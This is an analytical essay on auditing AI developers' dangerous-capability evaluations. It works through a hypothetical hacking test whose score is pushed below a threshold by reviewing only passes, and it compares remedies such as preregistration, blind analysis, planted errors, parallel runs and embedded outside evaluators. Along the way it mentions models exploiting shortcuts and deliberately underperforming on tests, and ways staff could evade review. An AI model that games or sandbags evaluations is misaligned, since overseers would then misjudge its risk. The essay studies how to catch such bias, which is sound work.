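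Whether an audit could reveal a changed test depends on what the auditor can examine. An auditor who only checks whether the developer followed its framework might find that it promised a test, ran one and got a score below the threshold. To notice the change, the auditor would need the earlier version of the test, its score of 58% and the reasons for removing each task. To judge whether the revision was one-sided, the auditor would also need to know whether anyone had looked for tasks that made the score too low.

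In September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord with the White House on policing their own AI development. According to news reports at the time, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. The reported terms don't distinguish changes that raise measured risk from those that lower it. They also leave open whether the auditor would see a test the company had stopped using.

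## Should changes that lower measured risk be checked harder than others?

Regulators could check every change equally, check risk-lowering changes harder, or base scrutiny on the size of the change and how close the result is to a limit. Suppose a developer has a capability threshold of 50% on a hacking test and is considering three changes to the test.

| Effect of the change | Equal scrutiny | More scrutiny for risk-lowering changes | Scrutiny by size and nearness to the limit |
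|---|---|---|---|
| Score falls from 58% to 45% | Full audit | Full audit | Full audit |
| Score falls from 30% to 25% | Full audit | Full audit | Light check |
| Score rises from 45% to 58% | Full audit | Light check | Full audit |

Under all three positions, a change gets a full audit if it moves measured risk from above the threshold to below it, as JPMorgan's new VaR model did for the CIO. The positions differ on how to treat changes that lower measured risk without affecting a decision, and changes that raise it enough to affect one.

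American nuclear regulation uses both of the unequal approaches. The federal regulation *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* lets a nuclear plant's operator adjust a method in its safety analysis without prior approval if the results are "conservative or essentially the same". If the adjustment makes the plant look safer, the operator needs approval first. If the operator switches to a different method, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must have approved that method for the purpose, whether the results make the plant look safer or less safe.

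A separate rule, eCFR's *§ 50.46 Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems*, covers calculations of how hot the metal tubes around the fuel would get if a reactor lost its coolant. An operator must report a correction within 30 days if it moves the calculated peak by more than 50 °F in either direction, but can leave smaller ones for an annual report. The sizes of rises and falls are added together, so a fall of 30 °F followed by a rise of 30 °F counts as 60 °F. If a correction of any size takes the peak above the 2,200 °F limit, the operator must propose immediate steps.

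Size alone would be a poor guide to how hard a change should be checked. A correction from 2,205 °F to 2,190 °F is only 15 °F, but it would end a breach of the limit.

### What is an audit worth?

The case for treating rises and falls differently rests mostly on cost. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an audit costs 0.5 units, 10% of changes are wrong, and an audit catches 80% of the wrong ones. A wrong risk-lowering change costs 20 units, because the developer may release a dangerous system, while a wrong risk-raising change costs 1, because it may delay a safe one. The audit of a risk-lowering change is then worth

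0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6

and the audit of a risk-raising change is worth

0.1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.08

If the developer makes ten changes of each kind, auditing all twenty costs 10 units and prevents 16.8 units of expected harm. Auditing only the ten that lower measured risk costs 5 units and prevents 16. Auditing the other ten as well would therefore cost another 5 units and prevent 0.8 more units of expected harm.

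This result depends almost entirely on the ratio of 20 to 1. With these error and detection rates, an audit is worthwhile once a wrong change would cause a loss of more than 6.25 units. Delaying a system that would have sped up medical research might well cause that much loss, in which case a rise in measured risk that blocks its release should be audited too. But a wrong fall from 30% to 25% may cause a loss of only 2 units, since the developer would have released the system anyway, so an audit would prevent an expected loss of just 0.16 units.

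A wrong risk figure does most harm when it changes a decision, which favours scrutinising changes according to their size and how close the measured risk is to the limit. Among changes that could alter a decision, those that lower measured risk still warrant more scrutiny if releasing a dangerous system is worse than delaying a safe one.

The value of an audit also depends on who bears the harm from an error. If a change that wrongly lowers measured risk does 20 units of harm to society but the developer bears only 5 of them, the audit is worth 0.4 units to the developer, which is less than it costs. A developer that calculated this honestly would skip the audit, so someone else would have to require it.

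Another argument for checking risk-lowering changes harder is that staff may already have checked risk-raising ones harder. Suppose staff miss 40% of the errors in risk-raising changes and 80% of those in risk-lowering ones. If auditors then review everything and catch half of the errors staff missed, 20% and 40% of the original errors remain, so the measure still tends to understate risk. If auditors review only the risk-lowering changes, 40% of each kind remain, which removes the bias but leaves more errors in total.

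This argument matters more if the gap is large, but few people have measured it. If the gap is as small as the 1.4 percentage points in Ferman and Finamor's experiment, the case for stricter checks depends almost entirely on how much harm a missed error would do.

A document published by the NRC gives a simpler reason to fully evaluate only changes that adversely affect safety functions. For any other change, a full evaluation would always conclude that the operator doesn't need a licence amendment, so it would be a waste of time. That holds only if people can tell in advance which changes are adverse, and in AI evaluation they often can't. When METR tried other reasonable curves, for example, recent systems' 50% time horizons fell and their 80% horizons rose.

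### When overstatement piles up

If reviewers accept every rise in measured risk without much thought, errors that overstate risk will accumulate. Swapping the two pass rates in the earlier example of one-sided approval would leave VaR 20 points too high on average after five proposals, instead of 20 points too low.

People stop believing a risk estimate that is always far too high. When it gets in their way, they have a respectable reason to replace it in a hurry, as JPMorgan's staff did when they called the old VaR model too conservative. So unchecked increases in measured risk can lead to the kind of rushed reduction that the stricter rule was meant to prevent.

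The FDIC accepts cautious adjustments for dealing with uncertainty, but says they are not "an excuse to avoid improving models". Too much caution can lead users to discount a model's results, and assumptions that start out cautious may not stay that way. It mentions an extra cushion of capital as one alternative. This keeps caution separate from measurement, so managers learn more from a VaR of $100 million and a $20 million cushion than from a VaR of $120 million.

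The Federal Reserve's 2026 text omits this discussion and puts more emphasis on materiality, which depends on how much a bank's decisions rely on a model and what the model is for. This approach is closest to scrutiny by size, although neither factor covers how near the result is to a limit.

Accumulated overstatement is a good argument for equal scrutiny, but a lighter check on increases may be enough to prevent it. Drug regulation has such a check. Under eCFR's *§ 314.70 Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, a manufacturer can add or strengthen most warnings on a drug's label once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has received its application, whereas most other label changes need approval first. But the change must reflect newly acquired information, and there must be sufficient evidence that the drug causes the problem (Federal Register, 2008). An AI developer could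 likewise be allowed to raise a risk rating immediately but required to give evidence for it.

Anthropic has sometimes dealt with uncertainty by adding safeguards rather than by claiming a higher measured risk, as it did with Opus 4. This also had a drawback, because Anthropic says its own uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

### False alarms and delays

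Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a capability threshold, or "tripwire capability," that triggers further safeguards, partly so that developers don't need difficult and costly ones for models without the risk in question. A test that overstates risk partly defeats this purpose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in deciding which systems to audit. A low threshold imposes unnecessary audits, while a high one leaves dangerous systems under-examined, and people differ over which mistake they would rather accept.

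Delay can outweigh the benefit of an audit even for changes that lower measured risk. In the cost example, 90% of these changes are right. If waiting for the audit costs 1 unit whenever the change is right, the audit's average cost rises from 0.5 to 1.4 units, still less than its benefit of 1.6. If waiting costs 2 units, the average cost is 2.3 and the audit isn't worth doing. This favors short audits, reserved for changes that could affect a decision.

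*How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, a post on LessWrong, argues for tolerating many false alarms. If losing a flock is a hundred times as bad as responding to a false alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to prevent one attack. A commenter replies that the shepherd's neighbours may have less at stake. If a lost flock is only ten times as bad for them as answering a false alarm, they will stop coming well before the 99th, and nobody will help when there is a wolf. Auditors face the same problem, because their ratings protect people only if others believe them.

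A false alarm should reduce credibility more when the warning was more confident. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* compares a theory that each step has a 2% chance of causing disaster with a theory that the chance is zero. If both theories start out equally likely, three safe steps lower the probability of the first only to about 48.5%. If the first theory's figure were 90% instead of 2%, three safe steps would lower its probability to about 0.1%. This calculation is hard to do for a safety rating with no probability attached.

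The same post gives the example of a doctor who warns that 100 mg of an experimental drug may be unsafe, then 250 mg, then 500 mg. The patient survives each dose, ignores the next warning and dies at 1,000 mg. The doctor was right to keep warning because the danger grew with the dose. This is a fair defence of repeated warnings about increasingly capable AI systems, but not of a test that overstates the danger of every system because nobody has fixed its scoring.

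### Broken tests and relabelled changes

Checking risk-lowering changes more strictly could discourage people from repairing tests. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a hacking test gives credit for eight tasks that systems solve by an irrelevant shortcut. Reporting the fault would lower the score and start a long review, so the evaluator may not report it.

An account of § 50.59 published by the NRC describes an earlier version of the rule as effective at controlling changes but also "viewed as overly restrictive". Under a similarly strict rule, a developer with a launch date might leave faults unrepaired, though the account's description doesn't imply that operators did.

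This problem is worse under equal scrutiny, which also makes it harder to correct errors that understate risk. If staff already neglect those errors, a long review gives them another reason to do so. This is a reason to make the review easier for corrections that raise measured risk.

The FDA has a partial solution for changes in drug manufacturing. A company can ask it to approve a protocol that sets out the tests for a certain type of change and the required results. If the FDA approves it, later changes of that type may qualify for lighter review. An AI developer could similarly decide what counts as an irrelevant shortcut before anyone knows which systems would benefit.

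Staff may also relabel a change to avoid review. For example, they could call the removal of tasks a bug fix, or retire the old test and introduce a "new" one. Anthropic logged its narrower security standard for Opus 4 as a "minor revision", although nothing suggests that it chose the label to avoid scrutiny. Nuclear operators have to explain in writing why a change doesn't need approval and send the regulator a summary at least every two years.

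A rule based on figures is harder to evade than one based on labels, since an auditor can run both versions of the test and compare the scores. This supports using either the direction or the size of the change in score to trigger a closer check. But neither trigger works well for changes in judgement, such as a decision to discount a high score because the practice networks had no defenders.

### Where the comparison with banks weakens

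A bank usually has little to gain from a high VaR, but an AI developer may want a high score on a hacking or coding test because customers pay for capable systems. Its staff might then look hardest for errors that lower the score. If this reduced the share of risk-lowering changes that are wrong from 10% to 4%, the value of an audit would fall from 1.6 to 0.64, only just above its cost.

However, a developer can want a high score in its advertising and a low rating in its safety report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one had burdensome consequences. The pressure depends on what follows from a result, which is a reason to pay most attention to changes near a threshold.

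Rivals and customers can also test an AI system themselves once it is on sale, whereas hardly anyone outside a bank knows its positions well enough to recalculate its VaR. A rival may be eager to show that the system is more dangerous than its developer claimed. If outsiders usually find the error quickly enough to reduce the harm from 20 units to 5, the developer's own audit is worth only 0.4. There is therefore less need to single out risk-lowering changes for extra checks when outsiders can run the tests themselves.

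But outsiders usually can't test a system before release, or one used only inside the company. Few of them have the expertise or permission to test whether a system could help someone make a biological weapon. In these cases the developer's own figure may be the only one available, much as a bank's VaR is, which strengthens the argument for checking changes that lower measured risk harder than others.

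AI evaluations also change more often because systems outgrow them. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. Longer studies might give better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Thresholds may need to change too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects developers to reassess them regularly, partly because society adapts as AI improves. Frequent revision is therefore weaker evidence of a problem at an AI company than at a bank.

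It can also be hard to tell which way a revision moves measured risk. Suppose a system scores 95% on an old test with a threshold of 50%, and the developer replaces it with a harder test on which the system scores 40%. If the new threshold is 30%, the system is still over it. A rule that treated every lower score as lower measured risk would penalise developers for making their tests harder.

An auditor could instead run several older systems through the new test and check whether any ratings change. If a system that was over the old threshold is now under the new one, the developer has to explain why. This method is closest to basing scrutiny on how near a result is to a limit, and it works even when the two tests' scores aren't comparable. It is less useful when every older system was far below both thresholds, because the new test could then be too lenient near its threshold without changing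 any of their ratings.

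## What validation rules would counter the bias?

Suppose a developer sets a capability threshold of 50% and tests a new system on 100 hacking tasks. The system passes 54. Reviewers read the 54 successful attempts, find 16 in which the system took a shortcut that wouldn't work against a real target, and drop those tasks. They report 38 passes out of 84, or 45%, which is below the threshold.

Nobody has read the 46 failed attempts. In ten of them, the system completed the task but a faulty grader rejected its answer. Correcting those ten raises the system's passes from 38 to 48 of 84, or from 45% to 57%. The reviewers were right about all 16 shortcuts, but because they didn't check the failures, their review put the system on the wrong side of the threshold.

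Several rules could prevent this bias, but nobody seems to have measured how much any of them reduces it in AI safety evaluation. The case for them therefore rests on experience in physics, psychology and banking, and on a few evaluations that used them.

### Reading the failures as well as the passes

The most direct remedy is to check passes and failures equally. The developer mixes all 100 attempts in random order and has two reviewers read each one. For every attempt, both reviewers judge whether the system really did the task and whether the grader got it right. If each attempt takes an hour to read, this adds 46 hours per reviewer to the 54 already spent. A developer that doesn't have time for this could check the same share of passes and failures, chosen at random, and scale up the results.

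Reviewers need to find only four of the ten faulty graders to put the system back at the 50% threshold, which is 42 passes on the 84 remaining tasks. If they have a 50% chance of spotting each faulty grader, independently of the others, they will find at least four about 83% of the time. If they have a 30% chance, they will do so about 35% of the time.

There is good evidence that both searches find real faults. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first put GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, then lowered it to about 6 hours after people reviewed the successes and disqualified those that exploited shortcuts. Passes can also be less useful than they look. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), AI agents attempted 18 real programming tasks and often wrote code that worked correctly but that a project couldn't easily use as it was.

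Failures can be just as misleading. When the UK AI Security Institute raised a system's budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A reviewer who never reads the failures can't tell whether a system lacked the ability or ran out of tokens. OpenAI recommends checking every assessment for faults that make the score too high and for those that make it too low, such as broken tasks, refusals and deliberate underperformance.

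A developer could evade the rule by demanding more proof in one direction, for example by dropping a pass on one reviewer's word but requiring three reviewers to overturn a failure. It could also have people read the passes and AI agents read the failures. Researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A developer that uses agents to save time should use them for both passes and failures.

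### Planting errors to see which ones reviewers find

Even reviewers who read everything may be better at spotting graders that accept bad answers than graders that reject good ones. To measure this, someone outside the review team can plant errors of both kinds, perhaps in ten graders each, keep a sealed list of them, and count how many of each kind the reviewers report.

Suppose the reviewers find eight of the ten planted false passes but only three of the ten planted false failures. If they were equally good at finding both, a gap at least that large in that direction would occur about 3% of the time, so they are probably biased. The developer can also use the two detection rates to correct the score. Suppose the reviewers also found 16 real shortcuts and three real grader faults, and reported a score of 41 out of 84, or 49%. At detection rates of 80% and 30%, there were probably about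 20 shortcuts and ten grader faults in all, which would make the corrected score 44 out of 80, or 55%.

The correction is rough because ten planted errors of each kind are few. Finding three out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate from about 7% to 65%. At 65%, about five of the failures would be real grader faults, and at 7%, nearly all of them would be. A precise estimate would require the developer to plant many more errors, each realistic enough that reviewers don't recognise it as planted. A developer that wanted a good result could plant false failures that are easy to spot. Someone also has to remove the planted errors before the score is used.

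Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into scans of ordinary bags. It is unclear whether the method would work on AI evaluators, but a trial at one company would give more direct evidence of asymmetric scrutiny than most of what exists now.

### Registering the method before the result

After the reviewers find the faulty tasks, they have to decide how to score them. They could drop a task with a shortcut or count it as a failure, and they could count a wrongly rejected answer as a pass or drop that task.

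| | Correct the ten faulty grades | Drop the ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the 16 tasks with shortcuts | 48 of 84 (57%) | 38 of 74 (51%) |
| Count the 16 as failures | 48 of 100 (48%) | 38 of 90 (42%) |

All four can be defended, and METR normally counts cheating as a failure. So even a developer that searched both piles fairly could get below 50% by choosing the scoring rule afterwards.

Preregistration prevents that choice. Before anyone runs the system, the developer writes down the tasks, the number of attempts, the definition of a shortcut, how each kind of fault will be treated and the score that would trigger safeguards. It then publishes the plan or gives a copy to an outsider. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), a machine-learning paper, describes a strict version in which the researchers recorded a digital fingerprint of their criteria before collecting data, so that any later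 edit would show. They never lowered a threshold after seeing results, and they archived any amendment before collecting the data it covered. They reported that the system failed all three registered first-stage tests.

Some scientific journals go further with registered reports. Reviewers judge the plan before the study starts, and the journal agrees to publish the results whatever they are. For the hacking test, an outside evaluator would approve the scoring rules before the test and then publish the score even if the developer disliked it.

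*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Preregistration matters because, in the paper's own experiments, the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent effect of scaffolds on safety. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that developers register their sampling strategy and decision criteria before they decide on deployment. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, would have evaluators report whether a public plan fixed the criteria for excluding tasks in advance. These papers make a good case that the problem is real, but none compares registered and unregistered safety evaluations to measure how much bias registration removes.

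The simplest way to cheat at preregistration is to run the system privately, see that it tends to take shortcuts, and then register a rule that counts shortcuts as failures. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried and which models they used. Readers need to know if researchers tried fifteen prompts, even though doing so isn't misconduct. But outsiders can't easily verify the disclosure without access to the developer's records. Vague wording is another loophole, since a plan to "exclude invalid tasks" could justify excluding almost any task.

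Registration can also make projects longer and more stressful, according to survey evidence cited in *Reproducibility* (2025), although researchers recommend it overall. A registered plan can also be wrong. If the developer isn't sure which of the four treatments is best, it could register all four and treat the threshold as reached if any of them gives 50% or more. *Safety Under Scaffolding* uses a related method, the specification curve, which reports the results under many reasonable analyses.

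### Freezing the method

A developer can also freeze its methods for a set time before a release, which stops late changes that the plan didn't foresee. Anthropic made at least four of its seven policy revisions within eight days before a major release, and a 30-day freeze would have kept each of those revisions out of the next release decision. But if a company releases a system every 45 days, a 30-day freeze leaves staff only 15 days between releases to change the methods.

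Staff can easily evade a freeze that counts back from the release date by testing an early version of the system and changing the method on the 31st day before release. The freeze would work better if it began before anyone ran any version of the new system. In the example, the 54% would then stay the official score unless the frozen method already included a search for shortcuts.

The main drawback of a freeze is that known mistakes stay in place. For example, a freeze might have delayed METR's March 2026 correction to its time horizons by weeks. The developer can reduce this problem by publishing the corrected score beside the frozen one. It could also let corrections that raise measured risk take effect immediately, much as the EBA proposes for stricter validation tests.

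### Hiding the direction from reviewers

Reviewers can't favour changes that lower the score if they don't know which changes lower it. Particle physicists have the most experience with hiding this information. In the KTeV experiment, software multiplied the true result by 1 or −1, chosen at random, and added a secret constant. *The Physics of the B Factories* (2014) explains that the researchers could then finish choosing their data and corrections without knowing which way each change moved the result.

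With a hidden multiplier of −1 and a hidden constant of 120, reviewers would see the hacking test's 54% as 66, and as 75 after they dropped the 16 tasks. They would know that dropping the tasks had changed the score, but not whether the true score had risen or fallen. *Considerations in the Interpretation of Cosmological Anomalies* mentions a stronger version, in which a second hidden offset also conceals the size of the change.

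This wouldn't be enough for an AI evaluation, because someone who drops a task the system passed knows that the score will fall. The developer would have to hide the passes and failures too. For example, reviewers could examine all 100 tasks and graders without seeing any attempts, looking for shortcuts and for correct answers that the grader would reject. They would finalize the list of faulty tasks before anyone compared it with the system's results.

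But reviewers find faults more easily when they can see a capable system's attempt, as Olivia Watkins of OpenAI pointed out about SWE-bench Verified. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) likewise warns that hiding the answer can severely hinder the search for systematic errors and prevent researchers from studying unexpected events. As a compromise, reviewers could read attempts from several systems with the names and the graders' verdicts removed. They could often guess whether an attempt had succeeded, but not whether it came from the system about to be released.

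*Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) describes a partial method that physicists also use. They look openly at a small part of the data to tune their analysis, then leave that part out of the final result. The developer could debug the graders on 20 of its 100 tasks and score the system on the other 80. For a score near 50%, this raises the standard error only from 5 points to about 5.6.

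Once researchers reveal the answer, they are supposed to accept it without changing any step. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) describes an unwritten exception, which allows a change if "people would regard you as stupid not to do so". Its example is a search for dark matter in which every candidate event occurred at midnight on the first weekend of the month. An AI developer will need such an exception, for instance if a server was down for half the test. Because the developer could abuse the exception, it should publish the scores from both before and after the late change.

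The evidence that blinding works is limited. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* describes a group that claimed to have discovered free quarks after making several corrections to its data and choosing which runs to keep. After the physicist Luis Alvarez suggested a blind analysis, the group published no further results on free quarks. This suggests that the earlier claims depended on choices the group made while it could see the result, but it's only one anecdote. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* disputes some of the historical evidence for bias. It notes that the big jumps in Klein and Roodman's four quantities coincided with large gains in accuracy, which suggests that physicists had switched to new techniques. The comparison of blinded and unblinded studies in the life sciences is broader but still imperfect evidence.

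### Running the old and new tests together

In a parallel run, the developer publishes both scores, 54% under the old method and 45% under the new one, and acts on the more cautious score until independent validation ends. The system therefore counts as over the threshold while reviewers check the change. The same rule would have kept JPMorgan's CIO over its limit in February 2012.

When METR changed its tasks and software, it published old and new time horizons side by side, which shows that evaluators can do this. It re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 systems it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available. An evaluator that wants to compare methods later has to keep old tests and systems working.

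Here the parallel run requires almost no extra testing, because both scores come from the same 100 attempts. Its main drawback is delay if the lower score turns out to be right. A developer could avoid that delay by rushing the validation or by retiring the old test before the new system is ready, which would leave no old score to publish. If the validators also read only the passes, the parallel run just postpones the mistake.

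Validators can go further by breaking the difference between the scores into causes and rejecting any fall they can't explain. In the example, the whole nine-point fall comes from dropping passes. Seeing that written out would prompt validators to ask what happened to the failures. JPMorgan's reviewers could have used this rule to reject the new VaR model, since its author didn't know exactly why it gave lower figures.

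The breakdown can depend on the order of the changes. METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's o3, in minutes, with each combination of tasks and software.

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 94 | 116 |
| New software | 78 | 119 |

If METR changes the software first, the software lowers the estimate by 16 minutes and the tasks raise it by 41. If it changes the tasks first, they raise the estimate by 22 minutes and the software raises it by 3. Much of this may be noise, since the confidence intervals are wide, but a developer could pick the order that suited it. The developer should therefore report both orders, or all four figures. A fall in measured risk can also be wrong even when it has been explained, as the example shows.

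### Moving the threshold with the test

Dropping 16 tasks may also change what a score of 50% means. To rebase the threshold, the developer takes an older system that scored about 50% on the original test and rescores it on the new version. Suppose that system passed 50 of the original 100 tasks, including 12 of the 16 dropped tasks, which it passed through shortcuts. On the new version it passes 38 of 84 tasks, or 45%. The threshold therefore becomes 45%, and the new system's reported score is no longer below it.

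If the older system had used no shortcuts, it would score 50 of 84, and the rebased threshold would be 60%. The new system would then fall below the threshold even after reviewers corrected the ten faulty grades. Rebasing can therefore lower measured risk as well as raise it, and the developer could choose whichever older system leads to a convenient result.

METR's new test raised some systems' time horizons much more than others', so a rebased threshold depends on which systems the developer uses as a reference. A developer with a threshold of 180 minutes could rebase it to about 280 minutes using GPT-5's figures or about 200 using Claude Opus 4.5's. It would have to name the reference systems and the formula before the change.

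### Keeping a running total

A developer that makes many small changes should log how much each one raises or lowers the score and keep a running total. If five more changes each lowered the score by two points after the nine-point fall from the dropped tasks, the log would show a total fall of 19 points. That might lead a reviewer who had approved each change separately to question them. Logging takes a few minutes per change. Staff could evade the rule by leaving changes out of the log, or by presenting a test as new so that its total restarts at zero.

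A lopsided total doesn't prove bias, though. METR had no release to protect, yet most of the variations it tried on its method in March 2026 lowered recent systems' 50% time horizons. Just capping task lengths at eight hours lowered them by 10% to 15%. An auditor can use the total to decide where to look, but still has to search for errors in the other direction.

### What outside evaluators can see

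Most of these rules depend on records that only the developer has. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard assurance levels so that readers would know what they have to assume to trust an audit's conclusions. An auditor with access to the original runs can check whether the 84 tasks were the right ones, but one who sees only the final report has to assume they were.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, on very different terms. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't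 see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

If Anthropic had produced the 45% result, METR could probably have found the original 54%, read the failed attempts and published its conclusion. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report, needs approval to publish, so it might find the ten faulty graders and be unable to disclose them publicly.

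On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Sam Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of that commitment. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

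Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models and review selected alignment evaluations and many transcripts from earlier runs. OpenAI has to approve the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, controls its own report and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. But it can't publish results about internal-only models, and it says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. A hacking test would fall outside the pilot's scope. If Transluce found a similar problem in an alignment test of an unreleased model, it could tell the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee but not the public.

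Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six from Apollo working at OpenAI for four months. If an OpenAI employee told the team about the original 54%, Apollo couldn't publish the figure unless OpenAI formally confirmed the statement or the team established it independently. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as explaining that it can say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

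Talking to staff matters because a list of dropped tasks rarely records who wanted them dropped. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't already approved.

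These arrangements are still a large improvement on the six days that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had on site. But the companies choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back.

### Power to stop a release

Under the announced terms, outside evaluators can examine a model, criticise it and in most cases publish their findings, but they can't block a release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that better methods can't remove a developer's conflict of interest and that independent evaluation has to address it. But an independent evaluator whom the developer can overrule addresses only part of that conflict.

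Under a stronger rule, the developer couldn't release the system until a named validator had approved the score. The board could overrule the validator only in writing, with published reasons. JPMorgan kept using 40 VaR models that its own reviewers had rejected, which supports giving validators real authority but doesn't show that blocking power leads to accurate scores. Validators get blamed more for dangerous releases than for needless delays, so they may become too cautious. A developer could also choose a friendly validator, or subject one to the kind of deadline pressure that JPMorgan's reviewers faced.

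Even a validator with full power to block the release would probably have approved the 45% figure. The file contained 16 well-documented shortcuts and did not mention the failures.

The last safeguard is to review the change after release and return to the old method if the new one doesn't hold up. JPMorgan went back to its old VaR model, but only after the losses. The developer could adopt the new method for 90 days while outsiders test the system. If validation isn't finished by then, or a better test gives 50% or more, the 54% becomes the official score again and the stronger safeguards apply automatically.

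This rule uses evidence that nobody has before release, such as what users get the system to do. Its weakness is timing, since METR's review of one Anthropic risk report took nine weeks. A developer can add safeguards to a system that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded or undo an attack. The developer could also keep extending the trial period until the system is obsolete.

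### Which rules are worth having

The rules below are ranked by how strong the evidence for them is and how little effort they take, with the best first. The order is a judgement, because nobody has compared the rules with each other.

| Rule | Evidence | Cost | Effect on the 45% result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search passes and failures equally | Good: audits find real faults in both | Moderate | Score becomes 57% |
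| Register the method first | Fair: strong reasons, little measurement in AI | Low to moderate | Prevents a late switch to 48% |
| Parallel run, cautious score binding | Fair: METR has run both methods | Low in testing, higher if it delays a release | 54% applies during validation |
| Explain the fall by cause | Fair: JPMorgan shows the danger of not doing so | Low | Shows that the fall came only from dropped passes |
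| Running total | Weak | Very low | Records a fall of nine points |
| Hide the direction | Fair in science, untried on this problem | Moderate to high | Removes the reason to read only passes |
| Plant known errors | Weak so far, but easy to test | Moderate | Reveals that reviewers miss faulty graders |
| Freeze the method | Weak | Moderate, since mistakes stay in place | Keeps 54% if the freeze starts early enough |
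| Rebase the threshold | Sound in principle, hard to apply | Moderate | Depends on the reference system |
| Validators who can block | Fair for authority, weak for accuracy | High | None unless they read the failures |
| Review after release | Weak | High if the danger is real | May correct the score too late |

Equal search alone would have turned the 45% into 57%. But a developer that could still choose its scoring rule might then have counted the shortcuts as failures and reported 48%. The smallest set that would reliably have caught the error is therefore two rules: read the failures as carefully as the passes, and register beforehand that tasks with shortcuts will be dropped and wrong grades corrected. A parallel run is the best third rule, because the developer already has the 54% and would only have to publish it and act on it while the reviewers finish.

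Even together, the two rules would fail if reviewers missed seven or more of the ten faulty graders, because the score would then stay below 50%. Planting errors would be the best way to find out whether that is likely.
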